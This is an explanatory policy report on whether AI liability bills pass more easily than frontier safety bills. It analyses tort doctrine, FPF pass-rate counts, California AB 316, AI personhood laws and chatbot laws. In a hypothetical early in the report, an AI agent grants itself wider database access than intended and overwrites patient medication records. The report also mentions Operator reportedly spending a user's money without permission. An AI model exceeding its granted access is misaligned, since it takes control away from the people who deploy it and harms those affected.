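# How AI liability bills and frontier safety bills fare in legislatures, and which better prepares for catastrophe

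## Liability after harm and rules before harm

Legislators who want companies to build artificial intelligence carefully can write two kinds of law. A liability rule determines who must pay after someone is harmed, and the injured person usually enforces it in court. An ex-ante rule requires a company to act before any harm occurs, for example by testing a model, publishing a plan for managing the model's risks, submitting to an audit or getting a licence. A public authority usually enforces it. US states, the US Congress and the European Union have all considered both kinds for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

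Whether liability bills pass easily while ex-ante bills stall, as is commonly claimed, depends a good deal on which bills are meant. "Liability bill" covers everything from a one-sentence clarification of existing law to a regime under which the developer pays for every accident, and ex-ante rules vary just as widely.

### What an injured person has to prove

Developers can already be sued under tort law, which lets people recover money for harm caused by someone else's wrongful or risky conduct. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges developed most of its principles case by case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023). Hyperdimensional's essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* adds that tort liability applies to software by default because no US statute gives software a general exemption.

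Suppose a hospital buys an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step computer tasks with little supervision, to merge duplicate patient records. To finish the job, the agent gives itself wider access than anyone intended and overwrites several thousand medication histories. A doctor trusts one of the corrupted records and prescribes a drug the patient is allergic to. The hospital cancels a week of operations and pays to rebuild its files. This case is fictional, but smaller mishaps of this kind have happened. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report on liability for AI agents, includes one in which OpenAI's experimental agent Operator reportedly spent a user's money without permission.

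The patient's most obvious claim against the developer is negligence, which has four elements: duty, breach, injury and causation. Duty is easy to establish here. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone owes reasonable care to the people whose bodies or property their activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. So the patient can sue a developer she has never dealt with. The hospital, however, may have signed away part of its claim in its purchase agreement with the developer.

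Breach means that the developer took less than reasonable care, perhaps by never testing how the agent behaves with access to a live database. Courts look at expert opinion and at what the rest of the industry does, and they treat a failure to follow common safety practice as strong evidence of carelessness. The patient would need the developer's internal records to show any of this, and getting them is slow and expensive. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), proposes that when a model has plainly malfunctioned, a jury should be free to infer carelessness from the malfunction alone. Courts would have to adopt that idea before anyone could rely on it.

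The patient's allergic reaction clearly counts as an injury. The hospital's lost revenue is less certain to count, because courts are reluctant to hear negligence claims for purely economic loss, and the two sides would probably argue over whether overwritten files are damaged property or only an expense. In a clearer example from Ramakrishnan, a negligently built sales agent defrauds a customer. Under existing doctrine, the customer has no negligence claim against the developer, because the developer had no duty to protect anyone from that sort of loss.

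To prove causation, the patient must show that she would not have been hurt if the developer had been careful, and that the link between the carelessness and her injury is close enough for the law to recognise. The second part usually means that the developer could have anticipated harm of this kind. The developer would reply that the doctor should have checked with the patient, or that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. The hospital's claim has a further weakness if it kept no backups. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains that most courts either reduce a claimant's damages by the claimant's own share of the fault or refuse them altogether if that share is the larger one.

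A successful claimant recovers compensation for losses and sometimes for pain and suffering. Courts award punitive damages only for egregious conduct. Most viable claims settle long before a judgment, and a case that reaches judgment can take years.

### When carelessness does not matter

Under strict liability, the patient would still have to prove her injury and its cause, but not breach, so the developer could be liable even if it had been careful. The law already applies this rule to some unusual and dangerous activities. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and argues that developing frontier AI belongs with them. Van der Merwe and colleagues think a court could conceivably agree, but they note that judges seldom add to the list and typically decline to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object once it has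 left the manufacturer's hands. The hospital's agent had left the developer's hands, so the patient's strict liability claim looks weak unless a legislature provides for one.

Product liability falls between the two. The patient must prove that a commercial seller sold a product, that the product was defective when sold, and that the defect caused her injury. Liability is strict for a manufacturing defect, where one unit or batch departs from its design. But every copy of the hospital's agent is the same, so her claim would concern the design or a missing warning. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) recounts that the doctrine for those defects has drifted toward negligence, so a claimant must now show that a reasonable alternative design existed or that the warning was inadequate. She might argue that the agent should have had read-only access by default, which is very close to arguing that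 the developer was careless.

She would also have to persuade the court that software is a product. Many courts have held that it is a service, or that the alleged harm came from ideas and words, though that is changing, at least for some designs. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot and an underage user, a federal court let product claims proceed over design features such as the lack of age checks, but dismissed those based on what the chatbot had said. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026), which describes the ruling, cautions that the health-related AI suits it surveys are mostly at an early stage, with no findings on the merits. If the agent had broken into the hospital's network while the developer was running it only on its own computers, there would have been no sale and so no product claim. Ramakrishnan concludes that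 ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

### Four types of liability bill

A legislature can change any of these rules by statute. The bills that do so come in four types, which differ in who pays whom.

A clarification settles an uncertain point of existing law. California, for instance, has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. The hospital's patient still has to prove duty, breach, injury and causation. The developer loses only one argument, which might have failed anyway, so the law shifts little of the cost of the injury to the developer.

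Other bills create a new ground to sue, often through a private right of action, which lets injured people enforce a statute themselves instead of waiting for officials. Illinois gave people that right over the misuse of their fingerprints and face scans well before the current wave of AI bills, and California has done the same for certain injuries from companion chatbots. A bill that let hospitals recover lost revenue whenever an agent exceeded its permissions would also create a new ground to sue. How much cost these bills shift depends on how many people can sue and for what, so a right that covers one kind of chatbot doesn't affect most of a frontier developer's business.

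Strict liability bills go furthest toward making developers pay. If one had been in force, the developer in the example would owe the patient compensation even if it had tested the agent for months and followed every industry standard.

A liability shield, by contrast, protects a company from some lawsuits, usually in return for meeting stated conditions. If a statute protected any developer with a published safety plan, the patient could have an internal email proving that the developer knew of the fault and still lose, depending on how the exceptions were worded. She, the hospital or their insurers would then bear the loss. Without a shield, compliance with regulations helps a developer's defence but does not end the case. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that conditional shields like this would weaken a company's reason to do more than the regulations require, and so freeze safety practice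 at an early stage.

Bills that shield developers from liability are also liability bills. A tally that combines them with the other three types will count bills that protect developers as bills that put pressure on them.

### The ladder of ex-ante rules

Ex-ante rules differ in how much they take out of the developer's hands. They run roughly as follows, from weakest to strongest.

| Rung | What it means for the developer |
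|---|---|
| Disclosure | It must publish certain facts about its models or its practices. |
| Mandatory safety framework | It must write, follow and update a plan for assessing and reducing severe risks. |
| Incident reporting | It must tell officials about serious failures within a deadline. |
| Third-party audit | It must let an independent body check whether it follows its plan or the law. |
| Power to block a release | It may release a model unless the law or an official forbids it. |
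| Licensing | It may not train or release a model until an official permits it. |

The top two rungs, a power to block and licensing, are easy to confuse. If officials have only a power to block, they must intervene in time to stop a model's release, whereas under licensing the developer can't release the model until they approve it.

Legislatures have found the less demanding rules much easier to agree on. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, compares six state bills with the European Union's code of practice for general AI models, a set of international industry commitments and a proposal from Anthropic. It finds that all nine require a safety framework, some publication of it, and work to assess and reduce risks. Incident reporting is common, though deadlines vary. Several state bills allow 15 days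 for most incidents and 24 hours where someone's life is in imminent danger.

Legislatures agree less on requiring audits and on stricter rules. California and New York both removed outside evaluation from draft bills and kept a much weaker requirement that developers disclose whether they had used an outside evaluator. Illinois kept outside evaluation as an obligation. New York also removed a duty to hold back models that pose too high a risk. OpenAI publicly called for licensing in 2023, and the idea has since returned in Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, one of which would require approval before any advanced model's release. Besides facing political resistance, a licensing system needs a dedicated agency and agreed standards for judging a model before it reaches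 the market. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* estimates that setting these up would take months, if not years.

Under an ex-ante rule, officials can fine a developer for not writing its safety framework even if its models have hurt nobody. But most of the state frontier bills address catastrophic risk, which they define by thresholds on the order of 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The hospital accident, with one patient's allergic reaction and a week of cancelled operations, falls far below those thresholds. It is the kind of harm that tort suits normally address, and a frontier safety law might not cover it.

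### Bills that contain both

Many bills combine liability after harm with rules before harm. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required safety protocols and the ability to shut a model down. It was also a liability proposal. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it would have held developers to a standard of care, defined by judges and juries, for harm that their customers caused to others. In Congress, the text of the AI LEAD Act on the Senate Judiciary Committee's website would make developers and deployers liable and require foreign providers to register.

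A bill with no liability clause can still affect lawsuits. If a developer violates a statute meant to prevent the kind of harm that followed, a court will often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. If a law required tests before an agent touched medical records and the developer skipped them, the hospital's patient would therefore have much of her proof of breach. Liability can also help prevent harm, because the threat of damages gives developers a reason to take care in advance. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) accordingly classes tort law as both preventive and responsive. It also notes that developers initially bear the cost of complying with ex-ante rules and typically pass it on to customers, while under liability the victim bears the harm first and must then seek compensation.

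### How a state bill becomes law

Most of the American laws in question come from the states, which all pass bills in much the same way. A legislator introduces a bill, and one or more committees hold hearings, amend it, and approve it or let it die. If they approve it, the full chamber votes. In every state except Nebraska, which has only one chamber, the bill then goes through the same process in the second chamber, and the first must agree to any changes. The governor can sign the bill, veto it or, in most states, let it become law without a signature. Legislators can override a veto only with a large majority, such as two thirds of each chamber in California and New York or three fifths in Illinois. Opponents can stop a bill at any of these stages, which are called veto points, and few bills get past them all. State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, by the count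 that Curl and Rozenshtein cite, and almost 150 became law.

Claims about which bills pass can be ambiguous because people use "passed" to mean a committee vote, a vote in one chamber, a vote in both, or enactment. Only enactment binds a developer, and many bills can clear one stage without reaching the next. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills cleared committee in Congress in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

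The other reason is that a bill can become law without provisions it once contained. Legislators may add an audit requirement in July and remove it before the final vote. In New York, the governor can also negotiate changes as a condition of signing, which the legislature then passes as a separate "chapter amendment". Someone who counts bill numbers will record a success for ex-ante regulation even if the final text is a disclosure law.

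### Comparing like with like

A bill that clarifies existing liability law seems easier to pass than a licensing bill, but a strict liability bill seems harder to pass than a disclosure law. There is some evidence for both comparisons. Hyperdimensional observes that American attempts to assign general liability to software developers by statute have mostly faltered, while CSIS finds that the heaviest ex-ante proposals in the states failed and the moderate ones became law.

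A fairer test would compare bills that place similar burdens on a frontier developer. It would match liability clarifications with disclosure duties, since neither changes much about how a careful company operates, and strict liability with audits, powers to block and licensing. The match is rough, because nobody can know what a lawsuit over a future accident would cost, and a new right to sue could impose almost any burden depending on its scope. Liability shields should be counted separately, because they are liability bills that leave developers with less to fear from the courts than before.

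## How often each kind of bill becomes law

*The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) has the count that comes closest to testing the claim. It tracked 210 AI bills in 42 states in 2025 for the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a non-profit that studies privacy and AI policy. Among bills that put duties on companies, it found that 26% of those on "liability and accountability" passed, compared with 24% of "technology-specific" bills, such as those on chatbots or frontier models, and 15% of bills on particular uses of AI, such as hiring or health care.

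Liability bills become law slightly more often than frontier safety bills, which is consistent with the claim. But the difference depends on how one counts, and most of the bills in the liability group are not about liability in the usual sense.

### How FPF counted

Gluck and colleagues counted bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. They left out bills that mention AI only in passing, changes to criminal law, and bills on subjects such as elections, housing and public education. They kept bills on the government's own use of AI if its suppliers would probably face new requirements. Of the more than 1,200 AI bills of all kinds that year, 12% became law, according to figures in MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. FPF's overall figure is 20 of 210, or about 9%.

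The overall rate is lower than the rate in any of the three groups for two reasons. First, the 210 bills include about 50 that put no obligation on industry, while all 20 that passed affect industry directly. Second, some bills count in more than one group. FPF's published shares work out to about 38 liability bills, 47 technology-specific bills and 67 use-specific bills, so the three pass rates imply about 31 successes, though only 20 bills passed. Utah's HB 452, on mental health chatbots, counts as a success in all three groups.

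The 26% is also hard to reproduce. It would require ten of the 38 liability bills to have passed, but Gluck and colleagues list eight, or 21%. They list ten of the 47 technology-specific bills as passed, which is also 21%, so by their lists the two groups passed at about the same rate.

They also use "enacted" for any bill that has passed both chambers, signed or not. They listed nine of the 20 as still awaiting a governor's decision, eight in California and one in New York. California's governor vetoed at least one of these, AB 1064 on children's chatbots, according to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026). Two more, SB 7 on automated decisions at work and SB 11 on digital replicas, do not appear in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation*, a later list of bills that became law. None of the three was in the liability group. Without these three bills, the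 technology-specific rate drops to 17% and the liability group again has the higher rate.

### What the liability group contains

FPF's "liability and accountability" group has four sub-categories: liability, AI safety, transparency and sandboxes, which are programmes that let companies test products under a regulator's supervision. The "AI safety" bills require things like safety testing and published safety protocols, which are ex-ante rules. The shares in Gluck and colleagues' supplement imply roughly 13 labels for AI safety, 14 for transparency, six for liability and two for sandboxes. About three quarters of the labels are therefore for ex-ante rules, counting both AI safety and transparency.

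The same supplement labels California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act "Strict Liability", but both are frontier safety laws that officials enforce with fines. Neither requires developers to compensate people injured by their models.

These are the eight passed bills in the group, sorted by the types set out in the background section.

| Law | What it does | Type |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 | Bars the defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously | Liability clarification |
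| California SB 53 | Requires safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports from large frontier developers | Ex-ante: safety framework, disclosure, incident reporting |
| New York RAISE Act | Imposes similar duties, with a shorter reporting deadline | Ex-ante: safety framework, disclosure, incident reporting |
| California AB 853 | Makes large online platforms provide data on where content came from | Ex-ante: disclosure |
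| California AB 489 | Lets regulators act against AI systems that claim to be licensed health professionals | Ex-ante: ban on a practice |
| Texas HB 149 | Bans some uses of AI, creates a sandbox and gives companies that meet certain conditions a legal defence | Ex-ante ban with a liability shield |
| Utah HB 452 | Requires disclosures from mental health chatbots and gives suppliers with documented safeguards a legal defence | Ex-ante disclosure with a liability shield |
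| Montana SB 212 | Limits the state's power to restrict AI ("right to compute") and requires a risk policy where AI controls critical infrastructure | Limit on regulation, with one ex-ante duty |

Of the eight laws, only AB 316 is purely a liability law that helps injured people, and it clarifies existing law. None of the eight imposes strict liability. The three with Republican sponsors, from Texas, Utah and Montana, all protect companies in some way, which fits Gluck and colleagues' observation that Republican-led bills often focus on liability protections.

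More ambitious liability bills got less far. The supplement's list of bills that passed at least one chamber but did not become law includes two from New York. S 5668 would have stopped chatbot owners from disclaiming liability for misleading answers that harm a user. A 8833 would have made developers of certain models strictly liable for injuries to people who were not using the model, however careful the developer had been. (The main report leaves A 8833 out of its matching list, so it may not have passed a chamber at all.)

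FPF's later list puts only AB 316, the Texas law and the Montana law under "Government Use/Liability", and moves SB 53 and RAISE to a heading for frontier models. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, but the heading leaves out some laws that create liability. California's SB 243 and New Hampshire's HB 143 both create a private right of action over chatbots, and FPF files both under chatbots. Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk* (2026) finds liability-expanding proposals in bills on sexual deepfakes, AI companions, pricing and health care, among other subjects. Counting how often legislatures create new grounds to sue would therefore require reading the enforcement clause of every AI bill.

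### Six liability bills against seven frontier bills

The claim compares only bills whose main subject is liability with bills that regulate frontier models. In FPF's count, liability bills received 2.5% of the category labels and frontier-model bills received 2.9%. Some of the 210 bills have more than one label, so there are more labels than bills. The percentages are consistent with a total of about 239 labels, which gives six liability bills and seven frontier-model bills.

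Two of the seven frontier bills, SB 53 and RAISE, passed (29%), as did one of the six liability bills, AB 316 (17%). If the Texas law counts as a liability bill, as FPF's later heading suggests, the liability rate rises to 33%, which is higher than the frontier rate.

The standard 95% confidence interval for the passage rate runs from under 1% to 64% for liability bills (one success in six) and from 4% to 71% for frontier bills (two in seven). These ranges are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats each bill as an independent trial, but legislators copy one another's bills, and both frontier successes came from large states with Democratic governors. The 2025 figures are compatible with liability bills passing far more often than frontier bills, far less often, or equally often.

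### Counts for 2026

Legislators in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in the 2026 sessions, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a review by Engine, which lobbies for startups. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new AI laws by 1 July, down from 121 by the same date in 2025.

Legislatures have been most active on chatbots. Brennen found more than 100 bills on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, and 14 laws. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states by late August and listed 11 laws from that year. Those figures put the pass rate at roughly 11% to 14%, about the same as for AI bills generally in 2025. The final figure will differ, because a later version of the Future of Privacy Forum's tracker has nearly 126 bills in 37 states,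 and California's governor had signed several more bills on chatbots and independent audits by mid-September (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*).

Most of the chatbot laws are ex-ante rules, which typically require operators to warn users that the chatbot is not human and to have a procedure for users who talk about harming themselves. Some also create liability. Oregon's SB 1546 lets individuals sue, and Tennessee's SB 1493 makes it a felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support and lets individuals sue for $150,000 in damages. The California and New Hampshire chatbot laws of 2025 already let individuals sue, though Engine calls Oregon's the first to do so.

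There is much less 2026 data on liability bills. *Citizens Group Says 25 States Are Eyeing AI Chatbot Laws* (Hanson, 2026) reported one group's April tally of 25 states considering laws that would expose AI companies to civil suits over chatbots, and three that had enacted such protections. This is a count of states at one point in the year, so it gives no pass rate. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), a one-page press release, summarises a technology trade association's year-end review. It says states "pursued" broad developer liability and names no such law that passed, but this is weak evidence that none did, because the release is so short and the association opposes these bills.

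Frontier bills were again few. Brennen found that a handful of states had introduced bills like California's and New York's, but that only Illinois was about to enact one. That bill, SB 315, adds a yearly third-party audit. Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protections for frontier developers' employees. By October, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) listed California, New York and Illinois as the states with frontier oversight laws. With so few bills, one more enactment leaves the pass rate almost as uncertain as it was in 2025.

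### Selection effects

Pass rates would be hard to interpret even with hundreds of bills in each category, because legislators choose which bills to introduce. A sponsor who expects a demanding bill to fail may write a mild one instead, or none at all.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose legislatures pass half of all mild bills and no demanding ones, whether the bills are about liability or safety. Sponsors introduce ten liability bills, eight of them mild, and ten safety bills, two of them mild. Four liability bills and one safety bill become law. The pass rates are 40% and 10%, even though the legislatures treated both kinds of bill the same way.

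Sponsors do seem to adjust. The privacy professionals' association IAPP, in *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), finds that broad, cross-sector proposals were even rarer in 2026 than before, while bills on specific harms and types of system had multiplied. Virginia's governor vetoed a bill on high-risk AI systems in 2025. HB 797 became law there in 2026, mainly because it required much less than the vetoed bill. Under HB 797, a commission is asked to study whether independent organisations could verify AI systems.

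In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that the administration considers onerous, but the order listed child safety among the subjects states should remain free to regulate. Brennen notes that child safety would have attracted attention anyway, but thinks the order may have helped push states toward bills on it. If so, chatbot bills succeeded partly because their subject was politically safe that year.

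Strong bills are often narrowed before the final vote. Connecticut's SB 2 started in 2025 as a broad framework for high-risk AI. The state Senate passed a version that dealt mainly with transparency, but it did not become law. A narrower bill, SB 5, succeeded in 2026. Frontier legislation also narrowed over several years. Gluck and colleagues point out that SB 53 and RAISE both omit the third-party audits and full shutdown capability that California's SB 1047 would have required. The same can happen to a liability bill if its sponsor starts with strict liability and settles for a clarification.

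Pass rates also depend on what counts as one bill. Legislators often introduce the same proposal in both chambers, as they did with California's AB 2023 and SB 1119 on children's use of companion chatbots. Only one of the pair needs to become law, so a tracker that counts them separately will show a pass rate of at most 50% even when the proposal becomes law.

A bill can also be enacted and then replaced before it takes effect. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the country's leading example of a broad law on high-risk AI, with a duty of care, risk management programmes and impact assessments. The legislature delayed it, and in May 2026 the governor signed SB 189, which replaced it with a law based on notice and disclosure. Both laws would count as successes for AI regulation in a tally of enacted bills, although the first never took effect.

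## California AB 316 and the narrow liability laws that pass

AB 316 is the only law in the 2025 count whose sole purpose is to help injured people sue over AI. Nobody in either chamber voted against the final text, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025. The law changes very little, because it removes a defence that no company seems to have used successfully.

### What AB 316 prohibits

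The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The one-sentence rule binds companies that use AI as well as those that build it, so it would apply to both the hospital and the developer in the earlier example of the agent that corrupted patient records. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), a staff analysis, adds that the bill covers everything from search engines to frontier models.

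The forbidden argument comes from the law of causation. If a contractor leaves a trench unfenced and a stranger pushes someone into it, the contractor can argue that the push, not the missing fence, caused the injury. Lawyers call the push an independent or intervening cause. A developer might similarly argue that even if it was careless, its AI then made its own decision, which broke the link between the carelessness and the injury.

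A defendant may still offer evidence that its conduct did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else shares the fault.

The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), the analysis senators had before their final vote, found no defendant who had succeeded by blaming the AI. Its one example of a defendant trying to do so is a Canadian case. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

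AI companies facing American lawsuits have preferred other arguments, according to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025). They have invoked the First Amendment's protection of speech and Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from suits over what their users post. They have also argued that the plaintiff failed to prove the elements of the claim, and AB 316 still allows all of these arguments.

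### A pedestrian's lawsuit

The same analysis applies the bill to a hypothetical company, XYZ Corp., which makes navigation software for self-driving cars. To save money, XYZ skips several recommended safety protocols and never properly tests how the software handles construction zones. A car running the software reaches an unmarked road closure, accelerates instead of stopping, and severely injures a pedestrian.

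The pedestrian has a good negligence claim with or without AB 316. XYZ owed the public reasonable care and breached that duty by skipping tests that a reasonable software company would have run. Working software would have stopped the car, and road closures are common enough that XYZ could have anticipated one. Before AB 316, XYZ could also have argued that the software accelerated on its own, and a court would have had to consider that argument. AB 316 bars it. XYZ can still argue that the car's manufacturer should have fitted a manual override, which might reduce what XYZ owes.

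Suppose instead that XYZ had run every recommended test, including in construction zones, and the software failed in a way nobody in the industry had seen before. The pedestrian would struggle to prove breach, and XYZ could present evidence that the failure was unforeseeable. She would probably lose, just as she would have before AB 316. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), another staff analysis, confirms that plaintiffs must still establish every element of their claims. One of the bill's supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, told the committee that the bill would not make a case easier to prove and was not the real AI liability regime the group wanted California to adopt.

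AB 316 could matter more as AI systems become harder to predict. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected the bill to have an effect when an AI does something its owner did not want and nobody can trace the action to a human design choice. Defendants in such cases will want to argue that the system behaved unforeseeably, and according to the California Legislature's analysis, the bill is meant to block that argument. Yet the final text expressly allows evidence about foreseeability. Judges will have to decide where the permitted argument ends, because the claim that nobody could have predicted what the system did is hard to distinguish from the claim that the system did it by itself. If they read the exception broadly, AB 316 will do even less than its supporters hoped.

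### How the bill passed

AB 316 drew three "no" votes in eight recorded votes, according to the history in LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Stage | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 12–0 |
| 6 May | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 11–2 |
| 19 May | Assembly floor | 70–1 |
| 24 June | Senate Judiciary Committee | 12–0 |
| 7 July | Senate Appropriations Committee, to hold the bill for a review of its cost | 6–0 |
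| 29 August | Senate Appropriations Committee, to release it | 7–0 |
| 8 September | Senate floor | 38–0 |
| 9 September | Assembly floor, to accept the Senate's amendments | 78–0 |

TechNet, a network of technology executives, warned that AB 316 would stop defendants from arguing about foreseeability, careful design and user error, and so might impose strict liability for any harm associated with AI. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that legislators were restricting what defendants could argue before deciding when plaintiffs could sue, and predicted that the uncertainty would discourage investment. The Assembly privacy committee's staff replied that the bill did not change the basis for liability, and that neither group had explained why a company should be able to escape liability by blaming its AI tool.

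By June, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce were making a narrower objection. They accepted the bill's aim but feared that a court might read it as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The criticism was fair, because the bill then contained the ban but no list of the defences that defendants could still use. The Senate added the list on 2 September and passed the bill six days later.

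The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego, which co-sponsored the bill with the Organization for Social Media Safety, told the governor that the amendments had removed the opposition. The California Senate Rules Committee still listed both business groups as opponents on 3 September, but its staff had last checked the list on the day of the amendment, so the groups may have withdrawn afterwards. The sponsors gave up little in the amendments, since they had argued all along that the bill only stated what the law should obviously be.

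The other supporters included labour unions, consumer groups and Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers. In its letter to the governor, *Request for Signature* (2025), the Children's Advocacy Institute recommended AB 316 as a way to promote safety "without a government program and without regulating AI". It compared the rule to dog-bite cases, where a negligent owner can't shift the blame to the dog. It also quoted the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that superhuman AI would most likely kill everyone on Earth, although AB 316 concerns only one defence in civil suits.

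The Senate Appropriations Committee thought the bill might cost the state money even though it needed no new agency. Without the defence, plaintiffs might win more often and file more suits. An eight-hour court day costs about $10,500 in staff time, so several long trials could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. State and local agencies that use AI might also face more claims and higher insurance premiums. The Children's Advocacy Institute predicted that ruling out the defence in advance would instead spare the courts years of motions and appeals. Both effects should be small if the defence would have failed anyway.

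AB 316 has been in force since 1 January 2026, Baker Botts, a law firm, notes in its guidance on the law.

### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have dealt with the same worry by declaring that AI is not a legal person. A legal person can make contracts, own property and be sued, as a corporation can. If a court gave an AI system that status, the developer might tell injured people to sue the system, which has no bank account or insurance. Cody Maynard proposed a similar law in Oklahoma to make sure that companies could not "shift off any accidents onto the AI", according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*.

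| Bill | Year | House vote | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho HB 720 | 2022 | 50–17 | 30–5 |
| North Dakota HB 1361 | 2023 | 85–5 | 47–0 |
| Utah HB 249 | 2024 | 58–11 | 19–6 |
| Tennessee SB 837 | 2026 | 93–2 | 26–6 |

The first two rows come from official records, the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022) and the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* (2023). The Utah figures come from a local news report, KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback*, and the Tennessee figures come from a bill tracker, PRIA's *Tennessee SB 0837* (2026).

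The vote margins are weak evidence of how legislators feel about AI liability, because the debate in the first three states was mostly about nature. Idaho's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, wanted to stop campaigners from winning legal rights for animals and natural resources, according to *Bill would bar Idaho's lands and animals from 'personhood'*, an Associated Press story in East Idaho News. The North Dakota campaign group NDCAN made a similar case in *House Bill 1361*, citing a push to give personhood to bodies of water. Utah's list of things that can't be persons includes AI, plants, weather and astronomical objects. The opponents KSL quotes were defending the Great Salt Lake and the rights of animals, and one had gone to court to free an elephant from a New York zoo.

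Tennessee's law is the only one of the four confined to machines. FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2026) summarises the enacted version, which excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and any type of machine from the state's definition of a person. In the Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the bill's sponsors mentioned companies that had appointed AI chief executives, candidates who had tried to run chatbots for office, and teenagers who had died by suicide after becoming attached to AI companions.

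None of these personhood laws requires a developer to do anything or gives an injured person a new claim. Counting them as liability laws would therefore raise the pass rate by adding four laws that place almost no burden on developers. Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, agreed in SAN's report that AI personhood would create serious liability problems, but he did not think it the most pressing issue and would rather see states settle whether a chatbot is a product or a service.

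### Chatbot laws and the deaths behind them

The chatbot laws that let individuals sue, such as Oregon's SB 1546, give injured people more than AB 316 does. If a child is injured after talking to a companion chatbot about self-harm, a parent who brings an ordinary negligence suit must persuade a jury that a reasonable company would have had a procedure for such conversations. When a statute requires the procedure and lets individuals enforce it, the parent no longer has to prove that point and can focus on showing that the operator had no procedure and that its absence led to the injury. The developer faces a real new cost, but only for one kind of product.

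Some of these rights to sue are even narrower. Tennessee's SB 1580, signed on 1 April 2026, bars developers and deployers of AI systems from advertising them as qualified mental health professionals. The law is less than a page long but includes a private right of action, according to a law firm's summary on LexBlog (2026). A company can avoid that liability by changing its advertising.

Families had begun suing AI companies before most of these laws existed. A Florida mother brought *Garcia v. Character Technologies* after her teenage son died by suicide, and in December 2024 another family sued the same company in Texas. The Assembly privacy committee's analysis of AB 316 cites the Texas complaint as an example of harm that courts were already dealing with. When Newsom signed the bill, its author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, spoke of "multiple cases where AI has coaxed children into self-harm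 or even suicide" in her office's statement, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*. In its letter to the governor, the Children's Advocacy Institute asked him to honour the memory of Molly Russell, a British teenager who died by suicide after social media algorithms sent her harmful posts.

Supporters of a chatbot bill can name children who have died and quote their parents, while the sponsor of a frontier safety bill has to ask colleagues to imagine an accident that has not happened. This difference probably helped the chatbot bills, but the sponsors' statements show only which arguments they expected to work. Idaho and North Dakota passed their laws denying personhood to AI by wide margins without pointing to any victim of AI, so a bill that costs companies little may not need a victim to pass.

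In 2023, 54 attorneys general from states and territories also signed a letter that described "a race against time to protect the children of our country" from AI. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more states followed on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The suits came too late to explain most of the chatbot laws, since Brennen had already counted 14 new ones that year by July. They are more likely to influence the bills of 2027.

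### The broader bills that failed

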